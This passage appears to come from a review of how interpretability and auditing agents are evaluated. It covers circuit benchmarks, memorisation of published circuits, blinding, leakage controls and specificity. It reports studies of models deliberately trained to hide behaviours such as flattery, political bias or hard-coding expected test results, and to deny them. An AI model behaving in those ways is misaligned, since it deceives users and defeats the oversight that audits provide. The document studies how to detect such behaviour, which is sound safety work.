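A system can also lose points for a correct finding that disagrees with the published explanation. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes a circuit in Pythia-160M in which head 2.6 is a "previous-token head". The agent's experiments did not consistently show this head attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 passages from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

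That figure is well above what a head with no preference would reach, since a passage offers many tokens to attend to. But it was measured on ordinary text, while the published role concerns one position in sentences about giving. The head could behave as Tigges and colleagues described on those sentences and do something else most of the time. So the result is evidence against "previous-token head" as a general description, but weaker evidence against the published account of the task. An agent that tests a head on new prompts, as this one does, is likely to disagree with the reference for this reason.

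The evidence on entity tracking is more direct because it uses prompts from the task. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 heads labeled "value fetchers" on 500 examples. If the label is right, each head should attend most strongly to the object in the box that the prompt asks about. By their figures, only 12 of the 40 do so in more than half of the examples.

| Head | Attends most to the correct object | Logit lens gives a wrong object from the prompt | Patching raises the correct object's probability by at least 1% |
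|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 29.7 | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

Heads 15.5 and 18.3 largely fit the description. Head 24.5 promotes a wrong object in two thirds of the examples, so an agent that reported this would be accurate but would probably be marked wrong. The patching results count less against the published label. A rise in probability suggests that the head had been interfering, and this happened in at most 18% of the examples for any head in the group. The 40 heads may retrieve the right object together even though many of them are unreliable individually. If so, the description is roughly right for the group, but component functionality accuracy wrongly applies it to every head.

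### Recalling the answer and guessing it

A larger problem is that the language model may have been trained on the papers. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind both systems, the name of the indirect-object circuit and one example sentence, and asked it about the circuit. It had no web access and ran no experiments. The answer they print gives the correct layer and number for all 16 heads that make up five of the six published groups. Its only errors in those groups are two extra heads listed as duplicate-token heads.

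*CircuitKIT* (2026) describes the indirect-object task as the most replicated one in research on finding circuits, so Claude's training data probably contains many accounts of it. The recall would still have been easy to miss. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper, and its results were imperfect even though it effectively knew the answer. One of the few signs of recall was a one-shot explanation of head 9.9 that used the phrase "name mover".

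The judge, GPT-5, can also describe the circuit from memory, though less accurately. It described the main types of head and correctly named several heads, but mislabeled two duplicate-token heads as previous-token heads. The judge might therefore match an explanation by the head's number rather than by its claims. The final hypothesis for head 9.9 begins with the layer and head number, and Haklay and colleagues do not mention removing such details before giving explanations to the judge.

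A language model that has memorised one circuit also has a good list of candidate components for others. Five of the seven published groups in Pythia-160M have the same names as groups in GPT-2 Small, and versions of the previous-token, induction or mover heads appear in the acronym and coloured-objects circuits. Tigges and colleagues found that name-mover heads and other familiar types emerge consistently in models of different sizes. The six tasks therefore provide fewer than six independent tests.

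A model can often guess how a circuit works even if it doesn't recall the published explanation. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude several times about the entity-tracking circuit. Each time Claude said it did not recognise the circuit, but it often outlined a mechanism broadly like the published one. In the answer they print, early heads link each object to its box, middle heads store the link, and late heads find the right box and copy the object to the end. Almost any method of solving the task would need steps like these.

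The guess is much less accurate in its details. It leaves out how the published circuit passes along the position of the right object until the value fetchers use it to find the object. Claude also suggested that retrieval in circuits of this kind typically happens in layers 8 to 11, but the value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29. A judge that has to choose among four descriptions would probably still match "copies the object to the final position" to the value fetchers.

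One way to control for guessing is to ask a model for the same answer without giving it any evidence from inside the target model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, where agents predicted how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted no better than agents that had only read the transcript. For the six circuits, the equivalent test would have Claude explain each component from the example prompts alone. If it scored nearly as well, the experiments would have contributed little to the result. Testing Claude on a circuit published after its training cutoff would rule out recall, but not guessing.

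### Adding noise to the evidence

Haklay and colleagues ran something close to this control on the indirect-object task by gradually spoiling the evidence. Whenever a system requested a result, they shuffled the numbers in it at random and returned a mixture:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result.

They shuffled the weights on the tokens for attention, the next-token probabilities for the logit lens, and the changes in those probabilities for patching. The system gets the true result when α is 0 and only noise when α is 1. They tried α values of 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, with three random seeds. For both systems, accuracy hardly fell as α rose to 0.7, but dropped substantially at higher values.

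The drop in scores shows that the systems use the evidence, because a system that only recited the published circuit would have scored the same with pure noise. Where scores stayed flat, Claude may have filled the gaps in the damaged evidence from memory, or the evidence may still have been good enough to read.

A calculation suggests that partly shuffled attention was often good enough to show which word a head attends to. The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens. Suppose that a head puts 0.80 of its attention on "Mary", the recipient, and spreads the rest evenly. With α at 0.7, "Mary" keeps 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24, while the shuffled part adds 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.56 to some other token. On this prompt, the head seems to attend to the wrong word. But the shuffle usually picks a different token on each prompt, while the recipient always keeps its 0.24. Averaged over many prompts, the recipient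 gets about 0.29 and every other token about 0.05, so the pattern is easy to find. With α at 0.9, the averages are 0.14 and 0.07, which are much harder to tell apart on ten prompts.

The logit lens is probably even more robust. If a head gives "Mary" a probability of 0.90 and the shuffle covers the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, then at α = 0.7 "Mary" has a probability of 0.27 and a random token has 0.63. That token will usually be an unrelated word or fragment, so a language model can ignore it when the other candidate is a name from the sentence.

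So the flat part can be explained without memorisation, but memory may still have contributed. The agent is instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results. A model that follows this instruction might report patterns in pure noise at α = 1 and still rely on memory at 0.6, where the evidence fits several hypotheses and one of them is familiar. An experimenter could test for this by giving the system clean results from one head labelled with another head's number. If the explanation matched the number instead of the results, the system would be remembering the paper rather than reading the evidence. The noise test covers only the indirect-object task, so it doesn't measure how much informed guessing contributes on the other five tasks.

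### Exchanging one head for another

Because published explanations have these weaknesses, Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't use published explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the target model's output nearly unchanged. A good grouping should put interchangeable heads together.

An attention head has two sets of weights. The key and query weights (KQ) determine which positions it attends to, and the value and output weights (OV) determine what it writes. For a pair of heads, the experimenter exchanges the KQ weights, records the next-token probabilities, and then does the same separately with the OV weights. The change in the output is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). With P for the original probabilities, Q for those after the exchange, M for their average, and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard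 measure of how far one distribution is from another,

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

It is zero if the exchange changes nothing. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is the mean of the two changes:

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

which Haklay and colleagues measure on 40 examples from the task.

The silhouette score turns these distances into a score for a grouping. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its cluster, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other cluster. Then

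s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A head's score is close to 1 if the head is much nearer to its own cluster than to any other, and negative if it is nearer to another cluster. A head that is alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. The grouping's score is the average over all heads.

In a hypothetical example, A and B are name movers and C is an inhibition head. Exchanging the KQ weights of A and B changes the output by 0.08, and exchanging their OV weights changes it by 0.12, so the distance between them is 0.10. The distance to C is 0.40 from A and 0.50 from B.

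| Grouping | s for A | s for B | s for C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} and {C} | (0.40 − 0.10)/0.40 = 0.75 | (0.50 − 0.10)/0.50 = 0.80 | 0 | 0.52 |
| {A, C} and {B} | (0.10 − 0.40)/0.40 = −0.75 | 0 | (0.50 − 0.40)/0.50 = 0.20 | −0.18 |

The measure correctly scores the first grouping higher, but C lowers that grouping's average just by being alone in its group. This also affects real circuits. Four of the seven published groups in Pythia-160M have only one head, so under this convention even a perfect version of the published grouping could score at most 10/14, or 0.71.

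Haklay and colleagues compared the systems' groupings with the published ones and with random groupings that used the systems' cluster sizes. The ± figures give the spread between runs.

| Task | Random | Published | Agent, mean | Agent, best | One-shot, mean | One-shot, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 ± 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.03 ± 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.08 ± 0.13 | 0.21 |
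| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 ± 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.07 ± 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.00 ± 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 ± 0.13 | 0.16 | −0.02 ± 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.00 ± 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 ± 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 ± 0.01 | 0.17 | −0.13 ± 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.09 ± 0.02 | −0.08 |

The greater-than task is absent, probably because all eight of its heads belong to one published group and a silhouette score can only be computed with two or more groups.

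On average, both systems beat random groupings on every task and score near zero on four of the five. Neither is clearly better. On entity tracking, the largest circuit, both are closer to random than to the published grouping, and even their best runs score well below it. These results are less favourable than "competitive" suggests. Haklay and colleagues describe random groupings that matched the cluster sizes but not the token positions, so the comparison with them may also overstate how well the systems did. Random groupings within each position would show how much the systems added to the information they were given.

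The published groupings don't score very highly either. The score for coloured objects is 0.02, so by this measure the experts' groups are hardly more coherent than the systems'. Either those groups are doubtful or the distance doesn't capture what their members have in common.

### Different groupings from the same system

The averages hide large differences between runs. On the acronym task, the agent's three analyses led to 15 groupings of the same eight heads, five from each analysis. The best grouping scored 0.30, nearly twice the published grouping's score, while a run one standard deviation below the agent's mean would score −0.19, about the same as a random grouping. A user who ran the agent once could not tell whether they had a good grouping or a poor one. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found a related problem with feature labels in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. The labels'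 automatic scores depend heavily on choices in the scoring pipeline, not just on the features.

Haklay and colleagues suggest running a system several times and keeping the grouping with the best silhouette score. This would help if higher-scoring groupings were also more accurate, so they computed Kendall's τ between the silhouette score and component assignment accuracy. τ is 1 if both measures rank the groupings in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It was 0.74 for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, 0.51 for acronyms, 0.38 for entity tracking and 0.32 for coloured objects, but only 0.03 for the indirect-object task in Pythia-160M. Choosing by silhouette score would therefore have worked well on one circuit and no better than chance on another, and a user with a new circuit can't tell in advance which case applies. The reported p-values are below 0.05 for all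 but Pythia, but they may be too low because each set of five groupings comes from the same component analysis.

The distance can mislead in two ways. Exchanging two heads that have little effect on the output will change little even if their functions are quite different, so unimportant heads may look interchangeable. Two heads with the same function may also look different if their layers are far apart, because each has learned to read the residual stream at its own layer.

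The measure also doesn't detect memorisation. A model that recited the published groups for GPT-2 Small would score 0.21, the same as the best one-shot run, so the score alone can't show whether the model in that run worked out the groups or remembered them.

The measure's main limitation is that it scores only how the agent groups the heads, not how it describes them. If the agent put the three name movers in one cluster and wrote that they detect punctuation, the silhouette score would be the same. The score also can't test the claims about head 9.9. Checking that the head does not respond to companies requires running it on sentences about companies. Checking that it carries no information about the name's identity requires patching in its activation from a sentence with a different recipient and seeing whether the new name becomes more likely.

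## Verdicts tested with the answer hidden

Agreement with a published circuit is weak evidence that an agent is reliable if its language model was trained on the paper. A stricter test uses a question whose answer the researchers know but the agent can't look up. Researchers can train a behaviour into a model, or run an experiment on the model and withhold the result, then check the agent's verdict against what they know. They can also run the same agent without the graph or the activations to measure how much access to the model's internals contributed.

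### What to withhold, and from whom

Blinding means withholding the correct answer, and cues to it, from anyone whose judgement it could affect. An oracle pipeline usually includes three language models that make judgements, and each needs different information withheld:

- The agent that investigates should not have the correct answer, the name of the task or any sign of which group a case belongs to. A folder called "spurious_cue_models" is enough to give the answer away.
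- The model that writes the feature labels should not know the question. If it knows that someone is looking for spurious cues, it may label a feature "irrelevant punctuation" instead of "repeated exclamation marks", and the agent then only has to read the label.
- The judge needs the correct answer in order to score the verdict. It should not know the experimental condition, meaning whether the agent had the graph. A verdict that cites features and layers looks well founded, so the judge may give it the benefit of the doubt.

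If the verdict is a plain yes or no, a program can compare it with the correct answer and no judge is needed.

One advantage of language-model agents over people is that an agent with no memory of earlier runs can repeat an audit without knowing the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that researchers can't repeat an auditing exercise with human teams who have learned the answer.

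### How the answer leaks

An agent that has not received the answer may still be able to work it out without using the target model's internals.

| Source of the leak | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The question | "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?" suggests that someone suspects it is | Matched cases where the answer is "no" |
| A feature label | "Irrelevant punctuation" | An agent with the labels but no edges |
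| The prompt | Dallas and "capital" together suggest Texas | An agent with the prompt but no tools |
| The target model's output | A model that is hiding a word admits that it is playing a game | An agent that can question the model but not look inside |
| Recall of papers | The circuit for Mary and John in GPT-2 Small | An agent with no tools, and answers that nobody has published |

Labels alone can be enough for a high score. Patel and colleagues' pipeline found the unnamed state or country in 97 of 100 prompts, although its grouping model received no edges. If an oracle that followed every path in the same graphs also found 97, that score would not show that following the paths had helped.

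Another control is to shuffle the graph's weights among its edges, keeping the nodes and labels the same. In the example of the message to a landlord, swapping the weights of the two inputs to "tenant distress" reduces the exclamation marks' total share from 0.53 to 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.32. An oracle that still attributes about half the influence to punctuation has not used the weights. The shuffled graph should still look plausible, for instance by having no edges that run backwards through the layers, or the agent may notice that something is wrong.

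These controls are most useful together. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time with no tools, 82% with labels only, 81% with a shuffled graph and 83% with the real graph. The labels account for 12 of the 13 points gained with the real graph, so the edges add almost nothing.

The best matched cases use the same prompt with different target models. Researchers could train one classifier on messages where exclamation marks go with urgency and another on messages where they don't, then ask the agent how each one handles the same message. An agent that works only from the prompt will give the same verdict for both classifiers, and one of those verdicts will be wrong.

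### An oracle that nearly always answers "spurious"

Researchers who build a test for spurious cues can easily neglect the cases where the answer is "no", because they spend their effort on planting cues. Suppose 90 of 100 test predictions rest on a spurious cue and 10 do not. Sensitivity is the share of the 90 that an oracle correctly labels spurious, and specificity is the share of the 10 that it correctly labels clean.

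| | Oracle A | Oracle B |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious cases it calls spurious | 88 of 90 | 75 of 90 |
| Clean cases it calls clean | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 84% |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 83% |
| Specificity | 10% | 90% |
| Average of sensitivity and specificity | 54% | 87% |

Oracle A has the higher accuracy, although it calls almost everything spurious. A program that always answered "spurious" would reach 90%, more than either oracle. The average of sensitivity and specificity is the expected accuracy on a test with equal numbers of spurious and clean cases, and by that measure Oracle A is barely better than chance.

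The difference matters more when spurious cues are rare. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 predictions, 100 of which rest on a spurious cue. A will flag about 98 of those and 810 of the 900 clean ones, so only 11% of its warnings will be correct. B will flag about 83 of the spurious predictions and 90 of the clean ones, so 48% of its warnings will be correct.

Ten clean cases are also too few to measure specificity well. Getting 9 out of 10 right is compatible with a true specificity as low as about 55%.

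### Circuit Oracle's three tasks

Tan and colleagues presented Circuit Oracle at two workshops of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. According to their abstract, the oracle performed comparably to or better than baselines on all three of its tasks, where the baselines did not use the attribution graph. The abstract gives no figures and does not describe blinding.

Comparable performance has some practical value, because one oracle handled all three tasks, while each baseline was specific to one. But where the oracle only matched a baseline, the graph did not lead to better answers than a method that ignored it. Either the graph or the language model behind the agents could explain the cases where the oracle did better. Separating these explanations would require running the same agents with a shuffled graph or no graph.

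The tasks also differ in how easily an answer could leak. Finding spurious features in the circuits of probes is open to the problem of oracle A, so a result there needs to include specificity as well as accuracy. Extracting the secret word from a model trained to play Taboo has a definite right answer, but it can be found without a graph. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that agents without internal access did very well on their Taboo models, because the models openly revealed what game they had learned. Karvonen and colleagues describe another shortcut, which is to list the concepts active just as the model's reply begins and pick one that appears nowhere in the conversation. An oracle could do this from a list of labeled features without using the graph's edges.

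The jailbreaking task measures control over the model more than the accuracy of a verdict about it.

### Planted decision rules

Several other studies with known answers examine whether access to a model's internals improves the verdict over reading the transcript alone, a question that Circuit Oracle's abstract leaves open. Tests of interpretability agents are older than attribution graphs. In 2023 Schwettmann and colleagues proposed FIND, a benchmark suite for automated interpretability methods that included its own agent. Minder and colleagues cite it as a model for theirs.

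The most relevant test for attribution graphs is *Pando* (2026). Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to follow hidden rules. Each input has ten fields, such as a car's colour, price and horsepower, and the model answers a yes-or-no question, like whether to buy the car. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. In a scenario about AI oversight, one path leads to "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

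An agent with an interpretability tool might succeed just because the target model's explanation reveals the answer. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. The researchers also controlled for this by training a third of the models to explain the rule correctly, a third to give no explanation, and a third to justify their answers confidently with fields that play no part in the rule.

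Every agent gets the same ten inputs with the target model's answers, and the output of at most one tool. GPT-5.1 writes the rule it infers, and GPT-4.1 uses that rule to predict the target model's answers to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage predicted correctly, and most figures have a margin of error of about two points. Only the agent in the second row gets the target model's own explanation.

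| Extra information | Models with no explanation | Models with a correct explanation | Models with a misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP, a refinement of gradient attribution | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

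When the model explains itself correctly, reading its explanation works better than any tool. When explanations are absent or misleading, gradient methods add roughly 3 to 5 points. Circuit tracing, which uses the same kind of attribution graph as Circuit Oracle, does not help. Zhong and colleagues say that every method without a gain is within about one point of the baseline, but circuit tracing is 1.7 points below it in the first column and 2.3 points below in the second. The margins of error are too wide to conclude that circuit tracing does harm.

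The agents also had to identify which fields the rule uses, and the differences were larger on this task. On models with no explanation, the F1 score was 61.6% without tools, 60.2% with circuit tracing and 78.4% with RelP.

This may be partly because gradient attribution gives one score per field, and the agent needs to know which fields matter. Zhong and colleagues analysed several methods' scores on car purchases and found that RelP's scores depended mostly on whether a field was in the rule, whereas the logit lens's scores depended mostly on which field it was. They did not include circuit tracing in this analysis, so they did not measure why it failed. It may have failed because the fine-tuning changed only attention weights, including those that help determine where the model attends. An attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it may leave out part of what the model learned.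 GPT-5.1 also received the tool's output all at once, and an agent that could follow paths and ask for more detail might have done better.

The baseline could be stronger too. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that samples 200,000 decision trees, keeps those consistent with the ten examples and combines their votes. It uses neither the model's internals nor a language model, and it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns. On models with misleading explanations, it nearly matched RelP. The program has an advantage because it considers only decision trees, and the rule is one. Even so, some of the apparent gain from looking inside the model could have come from making better use of the ten examples.

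Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on what any tool can add. Let X be a new input, Y the target model's answer to it, D the ten examples, V the model's own explanation and W the tool's output. For the best possible predictor,

0 ≤ (accuracy with W) − (accuracy without W) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The term I is the conditional mutual information, the amount of information W adds about Y once D, V and X are known. If this is 0.02 nats (a unit of information), the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the tool's output adds nothing relevant to the transcript, the gain is zero. An ideal predictor ignores useless output, so its gain can't be negative. Useless output can distract real language models, so a tool can lower their accuracy.

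### Training aims in activation differences

Minder and colleagues found a much larger benefit from internal evidence. They collected 33 fine-tuned models whose training had, for example, implanted false facts about baking, encouraged risky financial advice or taught the model to hide a word. The agent had to work out the aim of each model's training.

For each model, the researchers ran 10,000 ordinary texts through both the fine-tuned version and the original. They computed

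δⱼ = average of (hⱼ in the fine-tuned model − hⱼ in the original),

where hⱼ is the residual stream at token position j, halfway through the layers. They did this for the first five positions. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but the differences did. The researchers converted them into tokens with the logit lens and a related method, and also added multiples of them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered 20 everyday prompts. For a model trained on false baking facts, the tokens included "Culinary", and the answers filled up with recipes.

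GPT-5 received these results with no hint about the subject of the training, though it was told that the behaviour might be subtle or hidden. It could also send a few prompts to both versions of the model. The comparison agent got ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could send up to 50 more. GPT-5 mini graded each description from 1 to 5, using the correct answer and a marking scheme. For the false-fact models, a description had to identify the topic to get a 2 and include specific facts to get a higher grade.

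| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No internal access, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The agent with internal access did far better even with a tenth of the prompts, or with none. On specific details, the 29-point gap is a steadier measure than the abstract's claim of over 30 times better, because that ratio depends on a baseline of about 1%.

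The judge could probably tell which condition it was grading. The agent's descriptions printed in the paper refer to what happened under steering, and only the agent with activation differences had steered answers. Minder and colleagues tried other judges and found little difference, but the judges could share a bias. The gap is too large for bias to explain all of it, though bias could affect the borderline grades.

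A bigger limitation is that each target model was trained on a narrow set of similar texts. The researchers' tests suggest that this left a constant trace in the activations, a form of overfitting. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data for some of the false-fact models, no agent averaged above 2. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. The benefit therefore applies to models with one narrow addition to their training, and there is little reason to expect it for behaviour that develops during broad training.

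### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma-3-27B generates explanations of a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gives the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. Renaming the two parameters "a" and "b" reduces this mistake to 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names are an important cause.

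A pipeline called CHIVE finds such cases automatically. It samples 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations, and a language model picks out unexpected behaviours. An agent then investigates each behaviour by editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. The agent also writes an explanation, but Karvonen and colleagues score predictors only against the measured rates.

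Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers count a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. This defines in advance what counts as an effect, which the question about the landlord's message did not.

The design also includes several of the safeguards described above:

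- Half of the claims are false, so a predictor that always answers "yes" gets 50%.
- The false claims come from edits that the investigating agent had thought worth testing, so they are not obviously wrong.
- The model that describes each edit does not know its result, so it can't give the result away in its wording.
- A baseline predictor gets the transcript and the claim but no tools.

The predictor can still infer a little about the answer, because it gets the behaviour's original frequency. For example, eliminating a behaviour that occurs 40% of the time can't change its frequency by 50 points, so a low frequency means that some kinds of claim can't be true. The baseline predictor gets the same number, so this doesn't favour the tools.

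Claude Opus 4.8 made the predictions in the main experiment, with up to five calls to one of three tools that read activations. The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders with labeled features, and natural-language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written description. Predictions were measured by AUROC, the probability that a random true claim gets a higher score than a random false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, the tools changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero. Predictors built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also gained nothing from the tools. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to optimise the prompts and settings, which produced no gain either.

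The tools did affect individual predictions. For randomNum, a natural-language autoencoder described the model as probably generating an integer between min and max, which helped the predictor identify the misleading names. In other cases, the output missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, and the helpful and harmful effects cancelled out. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but the transcript already contained both. They stated that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the true claims.

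Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same kinds of tool work on models with planted behaviours. Fine-tuning a model for a secret word activates a concept that the conversation does not mention, so an agent can recognise it as out of place. In an ordinary conversation, the cause of the model's behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so a list of active concepts does not separate it from everything else the model has read.

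Karvonen and colleagues suggest that causal claims may need access to circuits or weights. An attribution graph might help because it has weighted edges, but they did not test one. Pando's negative result makes this approach less promising, although Pando used a fixed summary of the graph and planted rules. None of these studies tested an agent that follows the graph's edges on behaviours like the randomNum error.

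The predictors could not use steering or patching, because an intervention comes close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The result therefore applies to reading activations and provides little evidence about agents that can intervene. In practice, anyone who can edit the prompt and rerun the model would do that instead of asking a predictor. The test stands in for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

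Two further experiments support the case for a transcript baseline. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped researchers explain a model's behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two Claude models trained before the cases were published. In at least 60% of attempts, the published cause was among the Claude model's first three guesses. The autoencoder could still have helped to confirm the right guess, but a language model could have proposed it without examining the studied model's internals.

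The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Although a model in principle has complete access to its own internals, each predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, include case studies that use tools of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of these case studies don't compare the tools' findings with those of someone who only read the transcript, so it is usually unclear how much the tools added. They recommend treating causal claims based on tool outputs only as suggestive evidence.

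### Useful tools that do not help the agent

A tool can produce the right evidence without improving the verdict. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if a judge found that any guess matched the actual behaviour. Wrong guesses were not penalised, so the score measures sensitivity but not false alarms.

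With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best result, 58.0%, came from a tool that needs no access to the target model's internals. It has another language model write many different openings and returns the target model's continuations. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the milder training against confession, tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 points.

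Sheshadri and colleagues give reasons why good evidence may not help an agent. Agents often don't use a tool that would work. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Tools can also distract agents from what they were doing well. Steering a model towards honesty made it confess to faults it did not have. The agent pursued those faults, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

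The last reason is that the agent may not see what the evidence implies. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder turned up features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. When features about AI regulation appeared for a model biased against it, the agent asked about policy and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues could tell whether a failed run was due to the tool or to the agent because they looked at what the tools returned and what the agent did next, as well as the success rate.

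## Audits of how agents test their hypotheses

Several groups have checked the plans, code and results behind agents' explanations, because a score for the final explanation doesn't show whether the agent tested it properly. They found that some agents proposed sensible hypotheses but tested only part of them, misread the results or reported experiments they had not run.

### A benchmark built from known programs

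Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, studied 84 small transformers that each carry out a short program. In their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, an agent must explain 163 components of these models, 120 MLP layers and 43 attention heads. The benchmark extends InterpBench, an earlier collection for testing circuit-finding methods. To build InterpBench, its creators compiled each program into the weights of a transformer, then trained a more natural-looking model to compute the same steps in matching components, penalizing contributions from any other component.

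One of the models outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "c x a", the correct outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The program first marks every "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, then averages the marks up to each position. InterpBench includes a map from program steps to components, which for this model links the marking to the MLP layer in the first block and the averaging to one head in the second. Khan and colleagues used these maps to write the reference description of each component by hand, so the references don't depend on anyone's interpretation of experiments.

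They also gave each component one of five tags. An MLP layer can be an indicator (it detects a property), a mapper (it transforms one input) or a combiner (it merges several inputs). A head can be an aggregator (it summarises several positions) or a router (it copies content between positions). The tags are less informative than five categories would suggest, because 72 of the 120 MLP layers are mappers and 32 of the 43 heads are aggregators. Calling every MLP layer a mapper and every head an aggregator would be correct for 104 of the 163 components (64%).

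The agent, HyVE, gets the circuit's components and five input-output examples, but no description of the task. It studies one component at a time:

1. It plans and runs code that records activations or attention without changing them.
2. It states a hypothesis about what the component does.
3. It writes a test plan, which must include an intervention and the result it expects if the hypothesis is right.
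4. It runs the test and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. Its instructions tell it to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation.

When a hypothesis is refuted, the agent returns to step 2, with a limit of three hypotheses per component. In each stage that uses code, it has five attempts to get the code to run. After covering all the components, it assigns the tags and works out what task the whole circuit performs.

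| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code calls that run without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Hypothesis follows from the observation (0 to 2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
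| Soundness of the test plan (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored the descriptions, and the lower score counted. Both judges were also among the models being evaluated, but people who rated a sample without knowing which model wrote each description mostly agreed with them. Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.76 for component descriptions and 0.80 for task descriptions. The last two rows show human ratings of 17 components per model.

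### Incomplete tests and broken code

For 16 of the 17 components, each of the three commercial models proposed a hypothesis that followed fully from its own observation. This suggests that the main problems arise after the models propose a hypothesis, though only one person rated the hypotheses, and a hypothesis that follows from an observation can still be wrong.

One agent's planned test of the running-fraction model was incomplete. The agent hypothesised that the head in the second block reads the marks from earlier positions and computes the running fraction. It planned to ablate the head by replacing its output with an average value, then check whether the model's answers got worse. This would show that the model needs the head, but not how the head combines the marks. In a description of the same head that the researchers rated only partly correct, an agent wrote that it attends preferentially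 to "x" tokens. The head actually attends equally to all positions so far. For "c x a", equal attention to the marks 0, 1 and 0 gives the right answer, 1/3. Giving "x" twice the weight of each other token would give 1/2. Reading the attention weights would have exposed the error, but the planned ablation could not have.

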